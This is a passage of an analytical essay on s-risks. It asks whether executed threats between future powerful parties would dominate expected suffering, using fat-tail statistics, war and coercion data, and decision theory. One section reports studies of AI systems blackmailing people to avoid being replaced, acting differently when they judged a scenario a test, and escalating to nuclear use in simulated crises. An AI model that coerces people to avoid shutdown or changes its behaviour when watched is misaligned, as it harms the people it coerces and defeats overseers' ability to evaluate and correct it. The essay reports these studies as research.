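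Baumann thinks a lognormal is a plausible model of future suffering, because the amount may depend on a product of factors such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. He doesn't give a value for *σ*. Four independent factors that each have a *σ* of 1 give a combined *σ* of 2, but if all four rise and fall together, it is 4. Cruel values and failed cooperation might well go together, which would make the tail fatter than if they were independent.

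He also doubts that expected suffering varies across possible states of the world by more than about six orders of magnitude. The worst outcomes can still dominate within that range. If a factor of a million separates the mildest 1% of outcomes from the worst 1%, a lognormal distribution has a *σ* of about 3, and the worst 1% accounts for roughly three quarters of the total. If the same factor instead spans three standard deviations on either side of the median, *σ* is 2.3 and the share is about half.

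The hypothesis's relevance to threats also depends on what we rank. If we ranked complete futures by the suffering that actually occurs in them, the distribution would be very unequal simply because nobody knows how big the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann therefore prefers to rank states of the world at some later time, such as when civilisation has settled into a stable pattern, by the suffering we would expect to follow from each.

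On that version, executed threats could dominate even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that every possible state of the world leads to 10 units of ordinary suffering and has a 1% chance of an executed threat that causes 10,000 more. Each state then has an expected 110 units of suffering, 100 of them from threats, but the worst 1% of states accounts for only 1% of the total. The hypothesis could also be true because of terrible states in which nobody threatens anyone. Whether the worst outcomes dominate is therefore a separate question from whether threats dominate, although a fat tail would support both claims.

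### What wars show about severity

Interstate wars are the best-studied case of a fat tail in human conflict. In the Correlates of War, a widely used database, the median war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

Clauset fitted a power law to the larger wars in this database. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, did the same for three collections of conflict deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled data on 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civilian deaths. The first two papers report the exponent of the density, which shows how common each size is. That exponent is the Pareto index plus one, so the table lists it minus one. Cirillo and Taleb's shape parameter is the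 reciprocal of the index.

| Fit | Data | Pareto index |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 51 interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, 1823–2003 | 0.53 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | Conflicts, 1946–2008 | 0.54 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | Wars of all types, 1816–2007 | 0.63 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | Battle-related deaths, 1989–2014 | 0.64 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, AD 1–2015 | 0.67 |

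All of these indices are below 1. Taken literally, they imply that the average war kills infinitely many people, which is impossible. They do suggest that rare, very large wars account for most war deaths. But Chatterjee and Chakrabarti find indices between 0.48 and 0.81 for deaths in natural disasters and accidents too. Harms that nobody intends can therefore have equally fat tails, so a defender of the threats argument can't assume that incidental suffering has a thin one.

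The power-law fits rest on few large wars. Clauset began with 95 wars and fitted the tail to 51. In *how bad could a war get*, Stephen Clare and Rani Martin review seven fits to battle deaths, with indices from 0.35 to 0.74. Only two of the seven also tested other distributions. Both found that alternatives fit well, and one compared the candidates directly and found no reason to prefer the power law. The choice of distribution matters most beyond the range of the data. Clare and Martin report that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's fit gives any war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, or about a 1.2% chance of such a war by 2100. Another distribution could fit the recorded wars well and give a much lower probability.

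Even very large samples tend to underestimate the share of the total that comes from the most extreme outcomes. When Taleb and Douady simulated samples of 1,000 from a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, the top 1% accounted for about 41% of the total on average, compared with a true share of 66%. Samples of 100 million still averaged only 61%, because the largest values hardly ever appear. Uncertainty about the index also raises the share. If two distributions have the same mean and are equally likely, one with an index of 1.1 and the other with 1.9, the worst 1% of the mixture accounts for at least 38% of the expectation, compared with 22% for a single distribution with an index of 1.5.

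The list of wars is open to dispute. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, criticise the Correlates of War for counting a nineteenth-century war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides. As a result, the list contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Using another database, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars since 1800, they find strong evidence that wars became less frequent after 1950. The evidence is ambiguous for the very largest wars, because there are few of them. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also pick 1950 as the most likely date for a change in the distribution of battle deaths. Clauset, by contrast, calculates that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. Extending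 one distribution to AI systems bargaining over galaxies is a much bolder step than applying it to both halves of the twentieth century, which researchers already dispute.

### Why executed threats may differ

Large wars usually become large through escalation. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how battle deaths changed from year to year in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths sometimes rose or fell by a factor of 10 or even 100 within a year. A model that combined such jumps with realistic durations reproduced the observed range of war sizes, while models without escalation produced too few large wars.

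Alice's device, by contrast, destroys everything Bob owns in a single step, and she chose the size of the harm when she built it. The severity of executed threats would then depend on what threateners choose to threaten, a strategic decision that may have nothing to do with how battles grow. The analogy with war is closer if each executed threat provokes another. Even then, the type of war matters, because Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very deadly, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. It isn't obvious which type a dispute between AI systems would resemble.

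War deaths also measure total severity, but the comparison with incidental suffering uses severity per unit of resources. A war that kills a thousand times as many people generally uses far more soldiers and weapons, so its severity per unit of resources may be no higher. Applying the fat tail of war deaths to *s*/*t* would count scale twice, since the comparison already includes the share of resources used.

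Finally, these databases leave out encounters that ended peacefully. They include only wars that passed some threshold of deaths, so they can help estimate how bad a conflict gets once it has begun, but not how often threats fail and are then carried out. They do show that human conflict can cause harms thousands of times worse than the typical case, which makes it hard to rule out the same for executed threats.

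### When the average depends on the ceiling

If the severity of executed threats had an index below 1, like the fits for wars, the formula for the worst 1% would no longer work, because the total would be infinite. In practice, severity must have some ceiling, such as the worst suffering that a given amount of matter and energy can produce. The table gives illustrative average severities for two ceilings, as multiples of the mildest case. Any outcome that would exceed the ceiling is counted as equal to it.

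| Pareto index | Ceiling of a million | Ceiling of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |

The ceiling makes no noticeable difference at an index of 1.5, but at 0.5 it determines the answer, and about half of the average comes from outcomes that reach it. If the mildest threatened suffering were as bad as ordinary incidental suffering, *s*/*t* would be 2,000 with the lower ceiling and two million with the higher one. Changing only a guess about the physical limits of suffering would then lower the break-even probability in the earlier worked example from one in 2,000 to one in two million.

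Cirillo and Taleb face the same problem with wars, but their data has a ceiling, since no war can kill more people than are alive. They transform the data so that a distribution without an upper limit can describe it, fit the tail, and convert the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to the 2015 population, this gives an average of about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the recorded average. Raising the ceiling from 7.2 billion to 9 billion people raises the estimate only to about 40 million.

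That stability depends on knowing the ceiling fairly well. With a tail that heavy, the average rises about 13-fold each time the ceiling rises a thousandfold. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how much suffering one star system's resources could produce.

A more radical difficulty arises if there might be no ceiling. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined. He illustrates this with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Reordering the terms can produce any total, and nothing about the game favours one order over another.

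Few people expect to face the Pasadena game, so Wilkinson offers a more realistic model. In it, civilisation spreads until it consists of many clusters, so far apart that a catastrophe in one can't affect the rest. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The clusters' combined lifespan then has an extremely fat tail. If life in them could be either good or bad on average, the value of the future has fat tails in both directions.

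He approximates this with what he calls the Aquila game, in which each tail behaves like a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5. The good tail has an expected value of positive infinity and the bad tail negative infinity, so their sum is undefined. Making good futures more likely than bad ones doesn't help, because both expectations remain infinite.

Wilkinson accepts that the model may be wrong, because civilisation may be unable to expand forever or some physical event could destroy every cluster at once. But if there is any chance that the model is right, the overall expectation is undefined, because mixing the Aquila game with a well-behaved prospect leaves the game's tails in place. Someone who compares options only by expected value then can't even judge two breakfast cereals equally good when they lead to identical prospects for the future.

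This is awkward for anyone who defends the threats argument with an unlimited fat tail. If only suffering counts, the expectation is infinite rather than undefined, but incidental suffering would also grow with the clusters. Threats and incidental suffering would then both have infinite expected disvalue, so neither could account for most of the total. The defender needs a finite limit, such as a bound on disvalue, and with a tail this fat, whether threats dominate will depend heavily on where that limit is.

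Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory that can compare such prospects, rather than concluding that all choices are equally good. He also notes that some forms of risk aversion would avoid the problem. A theory of this kind might still rank preventing threats above preventing incidental suffering, even though it couldn't express that ranking as shares of a finite total.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

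Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) presents a result he called the dismal theorem. It assumes that limited data leave a fat tail of uncertainty about how badly warming could reduce consumption, and that a given loss matters more the poorer people are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of securing a little extra consumption for the future is infinite, so society should apparently give up almost everything today to provide it.

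To see how the two assumptions work together, suppose that each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times as bad as the previous one but a fifth as likely. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman didn't think society should pay an unlimited amount. He put a floor under consumption, which he linked to the value of avoiding the end of civilisation. The result then depended on the floor, much as the averages above depend on the ceiling.

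William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability distribution must have a fat tail, and disvalue must grow fast enough as consumption becomes very low. He thought the second assumption had implausible results, such as that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption, however small the chance of impact. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require policy to fail too, since governments could learn that warming was worse than expected and cut emissions.

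His first criticism also applies to threats. Fat tails in the physical scale of suffering produce enormous expected disvalue only if disvalue keeps rising with scale, which is a moral assumption we can't establish from data on severity. The point about learning applies less well. Warming takes decades, which leaves time to learn, and a long exchange of threats might also give the parties time to settle. But an automatic device like Alice's is meant to remove any chance to reconsider.

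### From fat tails to threats

Even if severity has a fat tail, a rare kind of event can contribute only so much to expected suffering. Suppose large threats are executed in a fraction *p* of possible futures, and all of these futures are worse than any of the others. They are then the worst fraction *p*, so they can't account for more of the expected suffering than the distribution assigns to that fraction.

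| Probability of large executed threats | Pareto, *α* = 1.1 | Pareto, *α* = 1.5 | Lognormal, *σ* = 2 | Lognormal, *σ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 22% | 37% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 10% | 14% | 46% |
| 1 in a million | 28% | 1% | 0.3% | 4% |

If the probability of executed threats is 1 in 1,000, they could account for most expected suffering only in the first column, and only barely. If it is one in a million, they couldn't in any column. A defender can reply that the future need not follow a smooth curve, because threats might add a separate cluster of extraordinarily bad outcomes far beyond the rest, as in the 10,000-unit example. That may be right, but the argument then rests on a specific claim about what threateners would do, and the general observation that bad things often have fat tails no longer supports it.

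Baumann would devote a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He points out that people pay extra attention to the worst wars, disasters and crimes but seldom take this to extremes. Police put much, but not all, of their effort into the most serious crimes, and hardly anyone plans for an earthquake that kills half the world's population. Present-day suffering also seems to have several large sources, since fishing and insect farming may be comparable to factory farming.

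He considers the objection that threats are an unusually clear way for future suffering to become extreme. He answers that large-scale threats seem very unlikely to materialise, and that people can construct equally vivid stories about a third world war. The first point is weaker than it looks, since nobody disputes that the worst outcomes are unlikely. The argument depends on whether "very unlikely" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and he gives no figure. The second point is better, because a detailed story about how something could happen tends to make it seem more probable than it is.

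In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding accepts a fat tail for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. The richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were more than three million people who had made their money in many different industries. The Brown Corpus, a collection of American English text, is even more skewed. Half of the text consists of 135 words, or 0.27% of its vocabulary, but the most common word, "the", makes up only about 7%.

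The worst 1% of futures could be equally varied. Besides executed threats, it might include sadistic dictators, AI systems that were designed to care about suffering but increase it because of a sign error, and civilisations that force vast numbers of digital minds to work. If the worst 1% accounts for 66% of expected suffering and threats cause a quarter of that, threats make up about 16% of the total. To reach half, they would have to cause about three quarters of the suffering in the worst 1%. Threats could still be the largest single source with far less than half of the total. Vinding adds that the worst source may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

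DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes a stronger case for focusing on the worst outcomes. The case depends on two conditions. A fairly small set of factors, which people today can influence, must account for a large part of expected suffering. Turning the worst futures into median ones must also prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from a median future would.

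The second condition fails if the distribution's tail is fairly thin and holds easily if it is fat. In a lognormal distribution with a *σ* of 1, reducing the suffering in every worse-than-median future to the median level would prevent, on average, 0.9 times as much suffering as the median future contains. The figure rises to 6.7 times with a *σ* of 2 and about 89 times with a *σ* of 3.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect a large gap. Familiar kinds of severe suffering may disappear without special effort, as medicine improves, people extend moral concern to more beings, and cultivated meat replaces farmed animals. Even if such suffering persists, a civilisation that settles space and creates enormous numbers of minds could contain far more suffering than exists today.

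These reasons support work on the worst outcomes, but only some of those outcomes involve threats. Incidental suffering can also reach extreme levels, and DiGiovanni's examples include detailed simulations of evolution and the spread of wildlife to other planets. So someone who accepts both conditions could still believe that indifference, rather than extortion, produces most of the suffering in the worst futures.

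DiGiovanni also concedes that s-risks may be very improbable, because there is no direct evidence of them and most intelligent agents will have goals other than increasing suffering. The point about goals does little to rule out incidental suffering or threats, since neither requires anyone to want suffering for its own sake. But a threat leads to suffering only if bargaining fails, whereas a harm that is useful and takes few resources to cause can occur without such a failure.

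## Estimating how often threats would be carried out

To judge whether threats dominate, we need to estimate how often bargaining would fail badly enough that someone carries one out. In the worked example where threatened suffering was 1,000 times worse per unit of resources, executed threats matched incidental suffering when the probability of execution was one in 1,000. At one in a billion, they would have been negligible by comparison. We have no observations of bargaining between galaxy-spanning civilisations, so any estimate has to come from human behaviour, experiments with present-day AI systems, or someone's judgement.

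### Threats between states

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and concern a material change, such as a troop withdrawal. Sechser excluded deterrent threats, which warn a target not to do something, and threats between states already at war. He included probable bluffs, because a bluff is often obvious only afterwards.

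The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. The dataset records whether the threatener used force and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died, but Sechser doesn't report how often a refusal led to force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter based on the same data, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force. Just over 30% of threats meet this standard, which suggests that some targets gave in only after force began.

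The chapter also lists about 40 threats by nuclear-armed states that failed by this standard. Many ended in fighting, as when Britain retook the Falklands, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States invaded Panama. Others were not carried out. The Soviet Union threatened Yugoslavia in 1949 but never invaded, and the United States did not attack North Korea for refusing to release the USS *Pueblo*. This list makes it implausible that states carry out only one refused threat in a thousand, let alone one in a billion.

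Most of these cases, though, resemble the bank that repossesses a house, because a state that wants territory can often take it by force if the target refuses. Sechser has a separate variable for threateners who got what they wanted by force. A threat to cause suffering is closer to a threat of nuclear punishment, which destroys things without giving the threatener anything it asked for. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are seldom credible in coercion, because using the weapons would bring sanctions and isolation, while the threatener's own survival is rarely at stake.

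The data fit that view but are too sparse to measure very low rates. Sechser's 210 cases contain 242 pairs of threatener and target. In 49 of these pairs the threatener had nuclear weapons, and none used them. Even if we generously treat all 49 as independent tests, an execution rate of 6% would have a 5% chance of producing no nuclear attacks. To support a rate of one in a billion equally well, we would need about three billion encounters without an executed threat.

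It also matters what we count as an encounter. For illustration, suppose there were 100 states throughout Sechser's 83 years, and that half of his threats ended in force. Each of the following rates describes the same history:

| What counts as one encounter | Illustrative execution rate |
|---|---|
| A threat | 1 in 2 |
| A year of relations between two states | About 1 in 4,000 |
| A diplomatic exchange, with 1,000 per pair each year | About 1 in 4 million |

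Someone who quotes a rate of one in four million may therefore expect the same number of executed threats as someone who quotes one in two, provided each multiplies the rate by the number of encounters it applies to. It would be a mistake to apply a historical rate per threat to every future contact between powerful parties.

In the raw figures, threateners with higher military spending than their targets won full compliance 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. Sechser finds a similar gap for threateners with nuclear weapons facing targets without them. This may be because powerful states make demands that targets are less willing to meet. In *Standoffs*, however, nuclear-armed states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most. These findings don't prove that power makes threats fail, but they give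 little support to the idea that very powerful parties would always be obeyed.

### Ransom and blackmail

Kidnapping for ransom is a closer parallel, since a kidnapper who kills a hostage loses what the family would have paid for. In a 2017 study of nearly 1,200 Westerners taken hostage since 2001, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of the think tank New America found that jihadist groups had freed about four in five of their European hostages but only about one in four Americans. Several European governments were widely believed to pay ransoms, while the American government refused to.

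The difference suggests that refusing to pay often ends badly for hostages, but it doesn't show how often kidnappers carry out their threats. Hostages also die from illness or during rescue attempts, and some groups killed Americans for propaganda, perhaps without seriously wanting a ransom.

People hear of blackmail surprisingly rarely. Katja Grace points out in *Where's all the blackmail* that many people have done things they would be embarrassed to see made public, that evidence is probably not hard to get, and that quite a few people seem to be amoral. Yet she can't remember ever receiving information that she knew someone had released to embarrass a victim. Blackmail may be rare because blackmailers reveal their own wrongdoing to the person most likely to retaliate. Or it may be common but usually work, in which case both sides keep quiet about it.

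If the second explanation is right, the cases we hear about are a misleading sample. Suppose 100 people receive blackmail threats, 90 pay, and the blackmailers expose four of the ten who refuse. If outsiders learn of those four and of two other refusals, they will think blackmailers carry out two thirds of their threats, when the true figure is 4%.

A reader of Grace's post suggests a bias in the other direction. A blackmailer who carries out a threat has good reason to hide the threat, so the secret may come out looking like any other scandal. Outsiders would then miss threats that were carried out as well as payments. Without knowing the size of either bias, we can't infer from the blackmail we see how often blackmailers follow through.

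### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with AI systems avoid this problem because the researcher sees every encounter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. All three models now have stronger successors.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

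At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated less extreme choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

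These games could support an execution rate of 95% if we count any nuclear attack, or 5% if we count only all-out war that a model chose. The lower figure comes from one event in 21 games. Even if the games were independent, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%, and they weren't really independent, because the same three models played all of them.

The rates also changed sharply with the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted that it would hold back.

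Payne's results are some evidence that clever parties won't automatically avoid disastrous conflict, but they are much weaker evidence about how often superintelligent parties would fail to avoid it. Payne gave the models fictional leaders to play, one of them tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. The games also rewarded winning, and nobody suffered if missiles were launched. The models could not inspect each other's code or sign a binding treaty, which future AI systems might be able to do.

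But role-play doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether models would resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to an account of the results quoted in the forum discussion *Was Anthropic's case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked*, Claude blackmailed someone in 55% of the cases where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. If that pattern is general, experiments in which models suspect a test will underestimate what they would do in a situation they believed was real.

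The 55% still isn't an estimate of how often AI systems would blackmail people in ordinary use. According to the same account, the researchers had to keep adding details, such as an unreachable chief executive and an imminent deadline for the replacement, until harmful action looked like the only option left. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular.

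The results also don't generalise easily from one system to another. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, which tested less advanced models, found that blackmail rates depended on the model's family rather than its size. Some models explicitly considered coercion and then decided against it. Payne describes similar differences in an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game where each player can cooperate or betray the other. Google's model was ruthless, while OpenAI's models remained cooperative even when opponents exploited them. If training makes this much difference, how often future AI systems carry out threats will depend partly on choices developers haven't made yet.

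The blackmail tests also measure how often models make threats, whereas the execution rate depends on what happens after the target refuses.

### Published guesses

Few people have published numbers for s-risks, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave some in a 2017 LessWrong discussion. Another user had suggested that an s-risk might be more than a million times worse than an ordinary existential risk without being a million times less likely. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.) Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than ordinary existential risks and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, work on s-risks would deserve priority only if the outcomes were more than 1,000 times worse.

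The guess is a ratio, so turning it into a probability requires an estimate of existential risk. If existential risk were 10%, the probability of an s-risk would be 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which is the break-even point in the example at the start of this section. But the guess covers s-risks in general. Of the scenarios under discussion, Christiano thought only conflict and a possibility he labelled "???" made sense as ways to get deliberately maximised suffering. The probability of executed threats alone would presumably be lower than 0.1%.

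Christiano also objected to the figure of a million. Suppose two moral views are equally likely. On the first, an s-risk has a disvalue of 2 million units and the loss of a good future has a disvalue of 1 unit. On the second, good things can be as intense as bad ones, so each outcome has a disvalue of 2 million units. The s-risk is 2 million times as bad as the loss on the first view and equally bad on the second, which averages to about a million times as bad. But the expected disvalue of the s-risk is 2 million units and that of the loss is about 1 million, so the s-risk is only about twice as bad in expectation. Comparing threats with incidental suffering requires the same care, because uncertainty about which minds can suffer affects both sides.

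A rough guess in a comment from 2017 is weak evidence. It is still more definite than Baumann's "very unlikely".

### When the argument behind the number may be wrong

Extremely low theoretical estimates of how often threats would be carried out deserve suspicion. A sceptic might trust theory over history or guesswork, and argue that capable parties would execute threats perhaps once in a billion encounters or less, because they can see that doing so is wasteful. But as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), when an argument implies that something is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is mistaken may be far greater than the probability it gives.

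Suppose a model of bargaining gives a probability of one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, suppose the probability is one in 100. The overall probability is then

0.99 × one in a billion + 0.01 × one in 100,

which is about one in 10,000. That is 100,000 times the model's own figure, and practically all of it comes from the second term. To keep the total near one in a billion, the sceptic would need to believe that the chance of a mistake was no more than about one in 10 million.

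Even careful experts make mistakes of this kind. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one of the forms of lithium in its fuel would play no significant part in the reaction, an error that accurate calculations would not have corrected.

The theory of threats has assumptions that could fail in the same way. For instance, Samin's policy of yielding at random still leads to a crash 3% of the time against a threatener that ignores incentives. If 1% of threateners ignored incentives, they alone would cause crashes in 3 of every 10,000 encounters with threateners.

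Someone who doubts that threats would often be carried out can reduce the chance of error by giving several independent arguments. If two arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. But most arguments that capable parties would avoid having threats carried out assume that the parties respond sensibly to incentives, so those arguments would all fail if that assumption were false.

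Defenders of the threats argument can't treat one in 10,000 as a finding either, because it depends on an assumed probability that threats would be carried out if the model is wrong, which is the situation we know least about. If that probability were one in a million, the total would be about one in 90 million. If it were one half, the total would be one in 200. Allowing for error makes it hard to dismiss executed threats with confidence, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of their probability.

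### Shrinking speculative estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take speculative estimates of expected value literally. The noisier an estimate is, the more weight we should give to our prior, meaning what we believed before seeing the estimate. If most charities do a moderate amount of good, a rough calculation that one of them does a thousand times more is more likely to reflect an error than an extraordinary charity.

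In a simple version, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate's standard error equals the estimate itself. An estimate of *X* then shrinks to *X*/(1 + *X*²), so 10 becomes about 0.1 and 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Above 1, a larger estimate has less effect because its error grows along with it.

That result depends on the thin tail of the bell curve, which makes a true value of 1,000 practically impossible. The earlier discussion of severity gave reasons to consider a fat tail. Suppose someone estimates that threatened suffering is 1,000 times, or a million times, worse per unit of resources than incidental suffering. Suppose also that such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The table compares two illustrative priors. The lognormal is centred on 1, with about two thirds of its probability within a factor of three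 of 1. The Pareto starts at 1 and has an index of 1.

| Original estimate | Median after shrinking, lognormal prior | Median after shrinking, Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 million | 16 | 5,000 |

With the lognormal prior, the estimate gets only a fifth of the weight on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 1,000 shrinks to about 4. The Pareto prior, which treats each further factor of 10 as ten times less likely, divides large estimates by about 200, however large they are. People who expect a fat tail therefore can't use Karnofsky's argument to dismiss very large estimates, although they should still reduce them a lot.

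Shrinking an estimate toward a prior can also raise it. Suppose a sceptic's model gives an execution rate of one in a billion and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Someone whose prior from human history is centred on one in 100, with a typical error of a factor of 10, would combine the two into roughly one in 2,500. The sceptic can reasonably object that human conflict is a poor guide to superintelligent parties, but then has to say which prior is better, because Karnofsky's method doesn't supply one.

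### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers and s-risk researchers think that a person with very thin evidence can hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This is called an imprecise credence, and it involves no claim that any point in the range is the right one. DiGiovanni and Clifton have both defended this approach to questions about the far future.

Suppose the probability of large executed threats could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in 100, and the severity ratio *s*/*t* anywhere from 10 to 100,000. With the other quantities as in the earlier example, the expected suffering from executed threats is between one hundred-millionth of expected incidental suffering and 1,000 times as much. If we have no grounds for favoring any part of these ranges, we can't say whether threats dominate.

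DiGiovanni's work on what he calls unawareness gives a further reason for wide ranges. We assign probabilities to outcomes we can describe, but many of the ways the future could go haven't occurred to anyone. A person in 1900 who listed the ways a war could kill millions would not have included nuclear weapons. Future parties may likewise discover a way to make treaties binding, or to get locked into a conflict, that nobody has imagined. We have no particular reason to think these unknowns cancel out. Christiano acknowledges them with his "???".

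The usual reply is that every choice implies an estimate of *p*. Suppose two projects cost the same. One would prevent 1% of expected suffering from threats, and the other would prevent 1% of expected incidental suffering. With *s*/*t* at 1,000, a donor who wants to minimize expected suffering should fund the first only if *p* is above one in 1,000. So anyone who funds it is acting as if *p* were at least that high, even if they give only a range for *p*.

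But a donor can make a choice that fits a probability without believing that probability. Suppose the project on threats becomes slightly cheaper. A donor whose credence was exactly one in 1,000 was indifferent between the projects before and should now choose the cheaper one. A donor whose range runs from one in a billion to one in 100 may still be undecided. The small discount doesn't change which project is better at most probabilities in that range, so no single number describes this donor's behavior.

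Adam Elga raised a more serious problem for imprecise credences in 2010. Suppose a friend offers you two bets on whether it will rain on a given day. The first wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if your credence in rain ranges from 5% to 95%, each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so refusing both seems permissible. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that if you know both offers are coming, you should evaluate them together, and taking both then beats refusing both at every point in the range. This answer is less convincing when the second offer comes as a surprise.

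In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argues that people who think they have no idea which actions make the long-term future better could still be guided by virtues in trying to reduce suffering. He doubts that our ignorance is so complete. In an earlier essay, he argued that such people could also adopt a form of consequentialism that doesn't lead to cluelessness. Either approach may give someone a reason to oppose extortion and cruelty, but neither shows whether threats dominate expected suffering.

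### Acting on a hypothesis without believing it

A person may prepare for threats being carried out while thinking that this will probably never happen. The EA Forum's *Altruistic wager* describes this sort of reasoning. Someone who doubts that animals are sentient might still become a vegetarian, because the harm of eating meat would be so great if they were.

*An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (Baumann, 2020) lists many hypotheses of this kind, including several about threats. We could wager that the future will bring serious conflict between powerful parties, that rational parties won't automatically stop blackmailing each other, or that defences such as surrogate goals won't work. If these hypotheses are false, threats will cause little suffering whatever we do, so our efforts matter most if they are true.

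Some of Baumann's wagers conflict with each other. People can do more good if effective defences against threats are possible, which conflicts with the wager that such defences won't work. If surrogate goals would prevent all the harm wherever people use them, that could be a reason to work on threats that surrogate goals can't prevent, or to work on incidental suffering instead. Someone who considered only the wagers that favour work on threats could easily overstate the case for it.

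Baumann recommends moderate adjustments in response to wagers and insists on keeping wagers separate from beliefs. Someone who accepts a wager should act as if the hypothesis were true without assuming that it is. This is easy to forget after spending a long time on one frightening possibility, and the mistake can distort estimates of expected suffering. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that powerful parties would ever carry out large threats, and decides that this is enough to justify studying them. If the researcher later estimates expected suffering as though such threats were certain to be carried out, the contribution from threats will be 100 times too large.

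## Whether larger threats are less likely to be carried out

The comparison between threats and incidental suffering multiplied a probability by an average severity. That works only if threateners carry out large threats as often as small ones. If *r* is the chance that a threat ends in execution and *S* is the harm it would then cause, the expected harm per threat is

E[*rS*] = E[*r*]E[*S*] + Cov(*r*, *S*).

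E stands for the average. Cov, the covariance, is positive if larger threats tend to have higher execution rates, negative if they tend to have lower ones, and zero if rate and severity are uncorrelated.

Suppose half of all threats would cause 1 unit of suffering if carried out, the other half would cause 999, and threateners carry out 1% of threats overall.

| | Small threats executed | Large threats executed | Product of the averages | True expected harm per threat |
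|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only small threats end in execution | 2% | 0% | 5 | 0.01 |
| Only large threats end in execution | 0% | 2% | 5 | 9.99 |

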